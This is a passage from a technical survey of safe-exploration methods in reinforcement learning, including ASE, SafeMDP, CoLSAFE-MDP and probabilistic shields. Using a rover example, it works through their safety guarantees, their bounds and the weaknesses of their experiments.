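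*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) divides the work this way when the supports are unknown but the minimum transition probability is known. It uses part of the allowed error to learn the supports, then treats them as known while it estimates the probabilities. A safe explorer that ran Algorithm 2 after the first stage would start using the bridge much earlier, and could refine its probability estimates by driving the real route. ASE doesn't do this, and its proofs would need some changes because they use a single interval for both the supports and the probabilities.

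### The way back must resemble known ground

ASE can keep expanding the safe set only under the assumption that the state-action pairs on some return path have close analogues inside the set, with Δ at most τ/4. With τ = 0.1, this means that a pair's transition probabilities can differ from its analogue's by a shift of at most 1.25 percentage points between outcomes.

The assumption covers every stage of the expansion, so the analogues don't all have to be in the yard. Suppose the rover faces a row of hills, each a little rougher than the last, and neighbouring hills differ by 0.02. The third hill may differ from the first by 0.04, which is too much. But once the rover has certified the second hill, it can practise there, and the second hill is close enough to the third. The rover can cross any number of hills this way, provided no single step in roughness is too large.

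If the assumption fails, the agent may stop improving, but it stays safe because its safety depends on the assumptions about τ and the correctness of the analogies. In a yard without a copy of the return drive, the rover would be left permanently with the safe set described above, which ends at the ridge. The search would find nothing more to practise, and the rover would mark the bridge as unsafe although it is safe. Its value from the base would stay 4.26 below that of a benchmark that includes the bridge.

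It is hard to say how often the assumption holds in practice. It can fail because the way back may require different manoeuvres from the way out. A rover that drives down a gentle slope must later drive up it, and climbing may put a load on the motors that it never experienced in the practice yard. A designer building a practice ground will naturally think of the manoeuvres needed to reach the goal, but must also include those needed to leave it.

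The agent also can't tell whether it rejected a pair because no safe way back exists or because it had nowhere to practise one. A designer could work out which by reviewing the rejected pairs, and could extend the yard.

### The theorem

Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE is Safe-PAC-MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action and also meets a PAC-MDP bound on its suboptimal steps, measured against the best policy that uses only returnable pairs. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

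H · m · |S||A| · 1/(ε(1 − γ)) · ln(1/δ),

where m is the number of tries after which the agent stops updating its estimate for a pair.

Most of the factors come from counting tries. The agent records at most m tries of each of |S||A| pairs, so it can make at most m|S||A| useful tries. While exploring, it reaches a useful pair within H steps with probability at least 1/2, so each useful try takes about 2H steps on average. By maximality, these tries are eventually enough to resolve each pair at the edge. Either the pair enters the safe set, or the search runs out of analogues and the agent plans again without the pair.

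The factor 1/(ε(1 − γ)) comes from the time after the agent has certified its route, when it follows an optimistic policy in a model that may still have the wrong probabilities. The proof, which follows Strehl and Littman, shows that if this policy is more than ε worse than the optimum, the agent must have a chance of about ε(1 − γ) of meeting a pair that it has tried fewer than m times, because no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The agent therefore collects useful tries at about this rate whenever it does badly, and since the number of such tries is limited, so is the time it can spend doing badly.

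The bound is very large even for the rover. Let the tolerated loss be 0.1, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.001 and H = 10, and count only the seven states and 14 pairs outside the yard. The number m grows as

|S|/κ² + ln(|S||A|/κ)/κ²,

where κ, for the rover, is ε(1 − γ)², or 0.001.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| m, tries per pair | 16.5 million |
| number of pairs | 14 |
| H | 10 |
| 1/(ε(1 − γ)) | 100 |
| ln(1/δ) | 6.9 |
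| Product | about 1.6 trillion steps |

At one step per second, the rover could behave suboptimally for 50,000 years without violating the theorem. If the designer accepts a loss of 1, nearly a quarter of the route's value from the base, the bound is still about 1.4 billion steps, or 44 years. Constant factors could make these figures considerably larger or smaller.

The contrast with the 160,000 tries in the yard shows how loose the bound is. It counts m tries for every pair, including those the agent never needs, and does not account for data from one pair being useful for many others. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for the algorithm CoLSAFE-MDP. The algorithm's exploration phase ends after at most D|S|N transitions, where N is the number of visits needed to learn enough about one state and D is the number of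 transitions allowed for each visit. The paper describes this as a worst-case estimate that assumes every state needs N visits of its own.

Such theorems are useful in practice because they rule out failures such as an agent stranding itself on the plateau. The safety guarantee, by contrast, doesn't weaken as the numbers grow and applies equally to every step.

### Experiments in two small worlds

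Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in the grid of islands and the platform game described earlier. In both, the agent has to reach a goal and can practise the necessary jumps where a miss does no harm. ASE and the other safe algorithms entered no unsafe states in five trials, while MBIE, R-Max and ε-greedy entered dozens to thousands on average.

The zeros are weak evidence of safety because each world had only five trials. An algorithm with a 45% chance of disaster per trial would still get through five trials unharmed about one time in twenty, so five clean trials can't rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. The case for ASE's safety rests on the proof, and the experiments mainly confirm that the program does what the proof describes.

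The experiments also don't test the assumptions behind the proof. The people who wrote the rules of these worlds also wrote the analogies, and they could read the smallest transition probability off their own code, which nobody can do for a real ridge. A more revealing experiment would give the agent a slightly wrong analogy, for example by making the far islands more slippery than the one where it practises, and measure how large the error must be before the agent comes to harm.

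The experiments provide evidence about efficiency, which the theorem leaves almost entirely open. Roderick and colleagues report that ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than other algorithms that also stay in an estimated safe set, including a safe version of R-Max. Since all of these algorithms were safe, the difference must come from how they choose which pairs to explore. Safe R-Max treats every unfamiliar pair as worth exploring, whereas ASE explores a pair only if it might help to open the route to the goal.

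How much exploration this guidance saves depends on the world. It works best when the route that looks best is also safe, or when the agent can quickly rule out a bad one. If a world had a thousand shortcuts that each looked slightly better than the bridge and each had a small chance of ending on the slope, ASE would investigate them one by one before trying the bridge. Results from two small worlds can't show how common such cases are.

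ASE keeps counts for every state-action pair and searches through all of them, which is easy in a grid but impossible for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Such a robot would need a way to describe its safe set without listing every pair in it.

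## When the dynamics are known but the safety function is not

The agent of Roderick and colleagues knows which rewards indicate danger but has to learn where its actions lead. Many machines are closer to the opposite case. A rover told to drive one metre forward usually does so, but its operators may not know whether the ground there is too steep. Turchetta and colleagues designed SafeMDP for this case. The agent knows the transition function, which is deterministic. Each state s has a safety value r(s), and s is safe if r(s) is at least a known threshold h. The agent does not know r, but it gets a noisy reading of r(s) when it visits s.

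This agent knows which state each action leads to, so it needs no minimum transition probability τ. It is uncertain only about the safety value of each state. If safety also depends on the action, the designer can insert an extra state between each action and its destination, which gives every state-action pair its own safety value.

### Intervals from a Gaussian process

To let readings from one place count as evidence about others, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of places are jointly normal. A kernel k(s, s′) states how strongly the values at two places vary together, and is usually higher for places that are close. From the readings y, the process computes a mean and a variance for every state:

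μ(s) = kₛᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₛᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹kₛ

Here kₛ lists the covariances between s and the measured states, K holds the covariances among the measured states, and ν is the standard deviation of the noise. The confidence interval for r(s) is μ(s) ± √β σ(s), where the scaling factor β sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the kernel at distance d is exp(−d²/8), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the threshold is 0. The rover takes a single reading of 2. The table shows the lower end of the interval for widths of 1.41 and 7.26 standard deviations.

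| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower end (1.41) | Lower end (7.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 1.07 | −1.72 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.07 | −4.59 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.13 | −6.92 |

With the narrow interval, one reading makes everything within about 2.1 look safe. With the wide one, the distance shrinks to about 0.5.

The right width depends on how rough r can be. The usual measure of roughness is the norm of r in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains the functions that one can build by adding up multiples of the kernel, and their limits. With the kernel above, any function that drops by 2 within a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 4.1. If it drops by 2 within a distance of 0.1, its norm is at least 40. Turchetta and colleagues assume a known bound B on the squared norm and set

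βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ),

where t counts the readings and γₜ is the most information that t readings could give about r. If the noise is bounded too, then with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains the true value, for all states and all t at once.

### Certificates that never lapse

A new interval can be wider than an earlier one because βₜ grows, or lower because noise made a reading low. The agent therefore keeps the intersection of all the intervals it has computed for a state. If the first interval is [0.5, 2.5] and the second is [−0.2, 1.8], the intersection is [0.5, 1.8], and its lower end is still above a threshold of 0. Intersecting never lowers the lower end lₜ(s) or raises the upper end uₜ(s), so the set of certified states never shrinks.

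Intersecting the intervals is valid because the theorem covers them all jointly, so if they are all correct, their intersection is too. But intersecting also means that if the agent certifies a state because of a wrong interval, the state stays certified however bad the later readings are, unless the program checks for an empty intersection, which would show that at least one interval was wrong.

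To certify states it has not measured, the agent uses a second assumption, that r is Lipschitz continuous: it changes by at most L per unit of distance. A state s is certified if some state s′ that the agent may already visit satisfies

lₜ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.

If the lower end at s′ is 3 above the threshold and L = 2, the rule certifies every state within 1.5 of s′. At that distance, the value could be 3 lower, exactly at the threshold. At a distance of 1.6, it could be 0.2 below the threshold.

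### Reaching, returning and expanding

Let Sₜ be the set of certified states. The agent may not simply visit all of them, since some may lie across unsafe ground or at the bottom of a crater. SafeMDP therefore keeps a smaller set Ŝₜ, the pessimistic safe set, which it computes with two operators:

- Reach(X) contains X and every state that is one action away from X.
- Return(S, X) contains X and every state in S from which some path through S leads into X.

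The update is

Ŝₜ = Sₜ ∩ Reach(Ŝₜ₋₁) ∩ Return(Sₜ, Ŝₜ₋₁).

A new state must be certified, reachable from the old set in one action, and connected back to it through certified states. Since each action has a single outcome, a path back is certain to work on the first try. The initial set must already be connected in this sense. The return test is a graph search, which takes much less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's linear programs.

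The agent then looks for expanders, states in Ŝₜ where a good reading might enlarge the certified set. To find them, it optimistically uses the upper end of each state's confidence interval. Suppose a state's interval runs from 1 to 5 above the threshold, with L = 2. The lower end certifies everything within 0.5 of the state, but a true value of 5 above the threshold would certify everything within 2.5. The state is an expander if any uncertified state lies within 2.5 of it. The agent drives to the expander with the widest interval by the shortest safe path, takes a reading and updates. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. Choosing the widest interval gains the most information per reading, but the next target may be at the other end of the safe area, so the drives can be long.

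### A set that is not yet closed

The pessimistic set can fail to be closed. Suppose three states form a one-way loop from b to s to q and back to b. The agent starts at b, where it can also wait, and its first reading there is high enough to certify all three states, so S₁ = {b, s, q}. The only other state one action away from b is s, which passes the return test because the path back through q is certified. The update leaves out q because it is two actions away, so Ŝ₁ = {b, s}, which is not closed because the only move from s leads to q.

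The only action at s leads to q, which is outside {b, s}, so an agent confined to that set would have no permitted action once it reached s.

The agent is safe because it has certified q. SafeMDP relies on a lemma that the agent can get from any state in Ŝₜ to any other without leaving the larger set Sₜ, and the algorithm's listing plans paths in Sₜ. But the paper's main text describes the search as staying within Ŝₜ and claims that a path always exists there. The loop is a counterexample, since no path from s to b stays within {b, s}. An implementation should therefore plan paths in Sₜ, as the listing does.

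The next update makes the set closed and communicating. Now q is one action away from s, so Ŝ₂ = {b, s, q}. A one-way loop of 50 states takes 49 updates to close, even if the first reading certifies every state in it. The algorithm of Roderick and colleagues would add the whole loop in one run.

While the loop is incomplete, the rover's return path depends on certificates for states it has not yet added to its set. Without the intersection rule, q could lose its certificate while the rover was at s, leaving the rover with nowhere safe to go.

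### What the theorem promises

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's path is safe. They also prove that the agent eventually explores everything it could hope to. Let R_ε be the set an agent would end up with if it knew r to within ε at every state it may visit, and repeated the three tests until nothing changed. R₀ is the same set for an agent that knows r exactly at those states. After at most t* readings, with probability at least 1 − δ,

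R_ε ⊆ Ŝₜ ⊆ R₀,

where t* is the smallest t for which t/(βₜγₜ) ≥ C|R₀|/ε², and C = 8/ln(1 + ν⁻²). The set may still lack states that would take an accuracy finer than ε to certify.

The number t* is far too large to plan with, as is the bound for Roderick and colleagues' agent. With seven states, the kernel and noise from the example, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, t* is more than three trillion readings. It also does not include the distance the agent drives between readings, which may be long.

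### A rover on Mars, with parts removed

The experiment used a real elevation model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into squares one metre wide. The simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, a rise of 58 centimetres per square, but the safety threshold was stricter, at 25 degrees, or 47 centimetres. The transition map treated the terrain as flat, so it showed every square as reachable, and all the danger lay in the unknown heights. The rover started on a fairly level area between a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could not climb out of.

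Each version ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| No return test | soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Return test but no safety test | crossed the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe action |
| No expanders | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
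| Random actions | attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover without a return test followed the rules about slopes but ran out of places to go, which happens when a rover's list of harmless actions is closed but not communicating. The rover without a safety test failed even though it checked that it could return, because every place on a flat map has a way back and so the check excluded nothing. A return test can be no more reliable than the evidence about the ground along the return path.

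Removing the expanders reduced coverage but did not endanger the rover. This matches the theory, in which the choice of what to measure affects only how fast the safe set grows. All of these results come from one stretch of terrain, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to get both safety and reasonable coverage.

### A factor of 2

For the Mars rover, Turchetta and colleagues fixed βₜ at 2 instead of using the value from the theorem. By their formula, the interval then extends 1.41 standard deviations on each side, and a normally distributed value falls below its lower end about 8% of the time. They explain that they chose this value to aim for safety at each iteration rather than jointly over all iterations.

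Even a 1% risk at each of 525 iterations would add up to 99.5%. The rover's real risk was probably much smaller, because errors at neighbouring squares tend to coincide and the 25-degree threshold left a margin of 11 centimetres per square, but the theorem cannot be used to calculate how much smaller. The experiment also decided which moves were safe directly from the current intervals, without the Lipschitz rule or the intersection, so the proof that certificates never lapse does not apply to it.

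The theorem's own factor would have been too large to be useful. In the example with noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, √βₜ exceeds 1,100 after 525 readings. The rover would need to read a single spot at least 9,000 times to certify it as safe, even if the spot were 20 noise standard deviations above the threshold.

This problem also affects SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends, and its variants. SafeOpt searches for a machine's best setting without trying unsafe ones, and it can jump from any setting to any other. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the valid factor with a rule of thumb and so lost its guarantee.

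They also show that valid intervals need not be so wide. Newer theorems allow a factor that the agent computes from its own data. If the assumed noise level is correct and below 1, the interval is μ ± bₜσ with

bₜ = ‖r‖ + √( ln det(I + K/ν²) − 2 ln δ ),

where ‖r‖ is the RKHS norm, or an upper bound on it. For the example, with a norm of 4, bₜ is 7.26 after one reading, which is the wide interval in the table, and about 8.1 after 525 readings of the same spot. A single reading of 2 is then enough to certify its own spot with a valid guarantee.

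The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows the norm for unfamiliar ground. If the terrain has a ledge where r drops by 2 within a distance of 0.1, the norm is at least 40 and the valid factor after one reading is at least 43. The reading of 2 would then fail to certify even the spot where the rover took it. A designer who assumed a norm of 4 would get intervals that are too narrow, and nothing in the formula would show the error. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound on the norm makes the agent overly conservative, while too low a bound may make it explore unsafely. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that invalid bounds led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on such a bound.

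One of two solutions is to estimate the safety function's norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Any such method must still assume something about the states the agent has not measured, because a sharp drop in the safety function there would not show up in the data.

The other approach is to base safety on the Lipschitz constant alone, as Fiedler and colleagues do. If the noise never exceeds E, a reading y certifies every point within a distance of (y − E − h)/L as safe. With y = 2, E = 0.3, h = 0 and L = 2, that distance is 0.85. The Gaussian process is then used only to choose where to measure, so a badly chosen kernel can waste time but cannot cause an accident. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that the Lipschitz constant is about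 as hard to estimate as the norm. An engineer can at least state it in physical units, such as how fast a slope steepens per metre. But as with τ, no amount of data can show that L is high enough, although two readings that differ too much can show that it is too low.

### Cheaper estimates

Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulates, because the standard computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of readings. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, from September 2026, keeps the operators of SafeMDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ, called the bandwidth. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores a few running sums for each state. A new reading changes the sums only for states within λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of readings.

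The interval around the average has a half-width of

Lλ + (noise term),

where the noise term shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n nearby readings. The term Lλ never vanishes while λ stays fixed. It is there because the readings come from up to λ away, where r may differ by as much as Lλ, and more readings from the same places do not correct for this. The safety proof needs only the Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, with no RKHS norm.

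The lasting error limits which squares the agent can certify as safe. In the test on Martian terrain, L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so Lλ = 0.08, and the agent had to avoid slopes above 29 degrees. The estimate can be too low by 0.08, the agent subtracts another 0.08 for the interval, and it subtracts a further 0.08 to certify an adjacent square. The agent can therefore be sure of eventually certifying a square's neighbours from that square only if the square's slope is below about 17 degrees. The error also adds to the loss of reward that the guarantee permits. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the tests, this permitted loss is always more than 16, while no policy can be worth more than 100 if rewards are at most 1.

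The comparison was with SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes.

| Mars test | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The theory predicts the gain in speed, but the claim of nearly three times as many safe states is harder to accept. The terrain is a 40 by 40 grid of 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe squares. The paper does not explain the figure. The tested version of SNO-MDP also stops enlarging its safe set once the best policy heads for the inside of that set, so it would certify fewer states even with equally good estimates. Its one violation occurred with a hand-chosen scaling factor, so it is weak evidence about valid Gaussian-process intervals.

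CoLSAFE-MDP's Lipschitz constant, L = 0.08, has not been shown to be right for Mars either, since the paper reuses the value from a synthetic grid. It implies that the slope changes by at most about 4 degrees between adjacent squares near the limit, and the slope may well change faster at the rim of a real crater.

CoLSAFE-MDP needs more iterations than the algorithm it is compared with, as the paper states. On a real rover each iteration is a drive, which can take far longer than a few seconds of computing, so trading more iterations for less computation helps mainly where the processor is the bottleneck. CoLSAFE-MDP also plans paths only inside the pessimistic set, so in the one-way loop it would find no path from s to b after the first update. The synthetic test did not reveal this, because every move on its grid is reversible.

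### When the rover may skid

SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that each action has one outcome. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (February 2026) allows random outcomes with known probabilities, while the safety function remains unknown. A single path back is then not enough, because the rover may skid off it.

Its return test searches backwards from the current safe set. It accepts a state if some action may lead to an accepted state and cannot lead outside the states that look safe. It then repeats the search among the accepted states until nothing changes, much as the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues repeats its tests. The agent can return from the remaining states with probability 1. The forward search for reachable states also continues until it finds nothing new, so it would add the whole one-way loop in a single update.

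In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a grid with unsafe regions. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.35, and otherwise to one of the two neighbouring diagonals. Over 80 trials in eight layouts, the explorer always reached its goal without violating safety. An earlier method that plans as if transitions were deterministic succeeded in 35% of trials and violated safety in the rest, although it could check whether its next intended state was safe. Zero violations in 80 trials is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence.

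The algorithm also has a version for continuous positions, which has no return guarantee because tracking sets of states takes too much computation. Over 425 runs, this version reached the goal in 70%, violated safety in 7%, and did neither in 23%. The deterministic method reached the goal in 42% and violated safety in 50%. When the robot was allowed to narrow its intervals by 1% each time it found no further target, down to a fixed minimum, it reached the goal in 88% of runs and violated safety in 10%. The paper attributes the violations mostly to badly tuned Gaussian processes, but it still treats a fixed scaling factor as sufficient, citing only earlier experiments.

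In another application, a robot arm has to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The agent computes a safe set for each container and stays in the intersection of these sets. As the containers move, the intersection can shrink and cut off the agent's way back.

### Certificates with an expiry date

A state's safety can also change over time, regardless of what the agent does. For example, a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole is safe only where there is enough light, and the shadows move. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) adapts SafeMDP to a safety value g(t, s) that depends on both time and state. The method uses a Gaussian process that gives more weight to recent readings, and it assumes a second Lipschitz constant, Lₜ, that bounds how much the value can change from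 one time step to the next.

With the earlier numbers, a lower end of 3 above the threshold and a constant of 2 in space, suppose that Lₜ = 0.5.

| Steps since the certificate | Radius still certified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 |

After six steps, the rover can no longer use the reading to establish that even the spot where it took the reading is safe. The agent can't intersect an old interval for a place with a new one, because they describe different values. Waiting at the base, the one action every earlier agent could fall back on, may also stop being safe.

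The return test has to change as well. SafeMDP requires only a way back to the previous safe set, because that set stays safe. Here the agent must be able to move into a state that will be safe at the next step, so the safe set at time t depends on the one at t + 1, which the agent has not computed yet. Wachi and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by using the readings up to t − 1 and both Lipschitz constants to find states that are certified safe through t + 1. They also favour targets with high safety values, because those states remain certified for longer.

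This test checks only the agent's next move, so it does not guarantee a way back. They prove that the next state is safe with high probability if the agent picks it from the safe set, but the set could become empty. Closure still makes sense in a changing world if the state includes the time, as with the valve with a timer in the section on closed sets. But the safe set can't be communicating in that case, because time only increases and the agent can never return to an earlier state.

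Wachi and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives in 100 randomly generated grids, and on a square kilometre near the lunar south pole.

| Method | Failures in 100 grid runs | Unsafe actions on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores changes over time | 36 | 17 |
| Models space and time separately | 25 | 14 |
| No safety constraint | 100 | 55 |
| Random actions | 100 | 47 |

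In the grids, every state that the full method classified as safe was safe, compared with 78% of those classified as safe by the agent that ignored time. This accuracy came with low coverage, as the full method identified only 43% of the safe states in the grids and 24% on the Moon. The agent that ignored time identified even fewer, 28% in the grids and 21% on the Moon.

These tests again fixed the scaling factor at 2, so the theorem does not cover them. The lunar test was also easier than real conditions because it interpolated light levels linearly between five images of the region, giving 200 time steps over about 15 days. The interpolated light changes gradually, which suits a Lipschitz constant in time, whereas the edge of a real shadow can cross a square quickly. Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps. To cover those, Lₜ would have to be so large that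 every certificate expired before the rover could use it.

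## Relaxing closure or return

An estimate of the safe set can be correct but too small to use. On the lunar map, the method of Wachi and colleagues certified only 24% of the safe states, and a rover never crosses the bridge if its yard lacks a copy of the return drive. Some methods therefore drop the requirement of closure, return, or both. They rely instead on an allowance for risk, a trusted fallback policy, a supervisor, or evidence that a place the agent can't leave is worth staying in.

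### A budget for harm

In a constrained MDP, every state-action pair has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Suppose sliding down the slope has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The rover can slide only once, so its expected total cost equals its probability of being wrecked, and a limit of 0.05 keeps that probability below 5% over the rover's lifetime.

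Suppose also that there is no bridge, so only the shortcut leads to the plateau. One crossing risks 10%, so a rover that decides without chance may never use the shortcut. More generally, each attempt adds 0.1 times the probability that the rover gets as far as making it, so

P(wreck) = 0.1 × (expected number of attempts).

A 5% budget therefore buys half an attempt on average over the rover's whole life, and even a 50% budget buys only five.

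A rover that may randomise can use its half attempt by tossing a fair coin once, crossing on heads and never crossing on tails. It has a 45% chance of reaching the plateau, a 5% chance of a wreck and a 50% chance of staying on the near side. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a similar example, where the best policy within a budget of 0.5 picks between two actions with equal probability, while a classic shield would block the costly action.

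Roderick and colleagues list randomised policies among the complications of constrained MDPs, along with constraints that hold for only some states. If 1,000 rovers each use the coin, the operator loses about 50, as the budget allows. With one rover, the risk is within budget only before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the rover takes a 10% risk, which the budget would not have allowed as a fixed plan.

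Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce such a budget while the agent is still learning. They compute β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. In the rover world, β is 1 on the slope and at the wreck, and 0 everywhere else. The agent's state includes its remaining budget q. When the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least β for that state, and their probability-weighted average may not exceed q.

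On the ridge with q = 0.05, the rover has to assign a budget of 1 to the slope, so the shortcut uses up at least 0.1. The rover can stay within its budget only by tossing a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and driving back, and by assigning a budget of zero to both the plateau and the base. The toss therefore uses up the whole budget, even if the coin sends the rover home. Without this rule, a rover sent home could toss again the next day, and it would eventually cross.

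The method does not keep the safe set closed, but it keeps a form of closure over pairs of a state and a budget. Every new budget covers at least the lowest risk available in the next state, so the agent always has a permitted action. With a budget of zero, the shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues. The method drops the requirement that the agent be able to return. Driving into the crater carries no risk of harm, so it uses none of the budget.

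The designer has to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and the estimate of β must never be too low. The usual method, value iteration, starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping it early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also computes an upper bound. In their tests, the shielded learner stayed within risk limits of between 0.1% and 5% throughout training. The largest test was a Pac-Man game with over 100,000 states, even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. On a grid where the agent had to get past lava with at most a 1% risk, the shielded learner needed much more training than an unshielded one, which could head straight for the goal.

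They also point out that the earlier probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues has no formal guarantee and can violate safety in practice. That shield does not track how much risk the agent has already taken.

*ProSh* removes the need for known probabilities. The agent learns a cost critic, which estimates the lowest future cost after each action, and the shield uses this estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost during training that depends only on the critic's accuracy. The agent still needs evidence before its first move, because a critic trained on data without slips may assign the shortcut zero cost, and the shield will then let the rover use it. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to protect the rover.

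*ProSh*, like many methods for constrained MDPs, limits the discounted cost, which can be low even when harm is certain. With γ = 0.9, a rover that keeps shuttling by the shortcut is certain to wreck eventually, but its expected discounted cost from the ridge is only 0.33. If it first waits at the base for 17 steps, the cost from the start falls just below 0.05. A discount factor of 0.99 for costs lengthens the necessary wait to 280 steps, but the rover can still get below 0.05 by waiting. Limiting the undiscounted probability of harm prevents this.

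### A backup policy instead of a certified region

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, from January 2026, replaces the certified region with a policy that the designer already trusts. This backup policy is cautious and may perform poorly. It can come from an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. The algorithm, SOOPER, never computes a closed set. Before each action, it checks whether the agent could take the action, then follow the backup policy forever, and stay within its budget d. The agent takes action a in state s at step t only if

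C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where C is the discounted cost so far and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a and following the backup policy afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

Finding the worst model consistent with the data would take too much computation. SOOPER therefore estimates Q in the average model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain, much as Moldovan and Abbeel do for the chance of return. The penalty in the theorem is large. With four state dimensions, noise of 0.1, a confidence factor of 2, γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1, an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step adds 5.4 to the estimated cost. An agent with a budget of 0.05 would need an extremely accurate model before it could leave the backup policy.

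After each episode, the agent refits its model and plans a new policy in simulation. A simulated run ends when the backup policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. The agent learns to avoid triggering the backup policy whenever it can safely collect more reward without it. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. Data from these places improve its performance and lower the estimate Q, which lets it take more actions.

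The proofs need the following assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs are Lipschitz continuous with known constants.
- The designer knows a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, the same kind of bound that makes Gaussian-process methods hard to trust.
- The backup policy meets the budget in every model that is plausible at the start. In the real world, it costs no more from any state than the best policy that respects the budget.
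- The agent starts afresh after each episode.

Under these assumptions, the paper claims that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every episode. It also bounds the regret over N episodes by a multiple of Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much information the agent can gain about the dynamics. Under this bound, the average regret per episode is sure to shrink to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

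The check seems too weak to guarantee safety when outcomes are random. Suppose there is no bridge, the budget is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the rover knows its world exactly. Crossing once from the ridge and then following the backup policy has an expected discounted cost of 0.09, so the rover may cross. If it succeeds, it has incurred no cost and is back on the ridge two steps later. The expected cost of another crossing is then discounted to 0.073, so the check passes again. The rover can keep crossing until it wrecks, for an expected discounted cost of 0.33, more than three times the budget.

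The probabilistic shield avoids this because it counts a risk against the agent even when nothing goes wrong, whereas SOOPER counts only harm that has already happened. The rover world is outside the theorem's assumptions because it has discrete states and no Gaussian noise. But the assumptions do not exclude a robot that repeatedly passes close to an obstacle, which takes the same kind of risk each time.

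In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks predicts the dynamics and the networks' disagreement measures uncertainty, so the theorem's constants do not apply. On five simulated tasks, the backup policy came from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that SOOPER stayed within its cost limit on all five, and did about as well as or better than every competing algorithm that also stayed within it. SOOPER also succeeded at balancing a pole using only small greyscale images.

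The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 decisions per second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the backup policy. This is good evidence that the method works on a fast physical machine with sensor and motor delays, but weaker evidence for a machine that nobody can retrieve, because someone can put a race car back at the start after each run.

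Each reset also renews the agent's risk allowance. If every episode allows a 5% chance of a wreck, an agent that uses its full allowance each time has a 99.4% chance of at least one wreck in 100 episodes. The paper lists two open problems, learning from a single run without resets and providing high-probability guarantees about particular states.

The paper criticizes methods that first expand the safe set and only then pursue the task. The agent must learn an exploration policy that is useless for the task, which wastes computation and data. The theory then covers only the final policy's performance, so the agent may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores. The paper also warns against pursuing reward only inside the current safe set, because the agent may never collect the data it needs to use the best policy.

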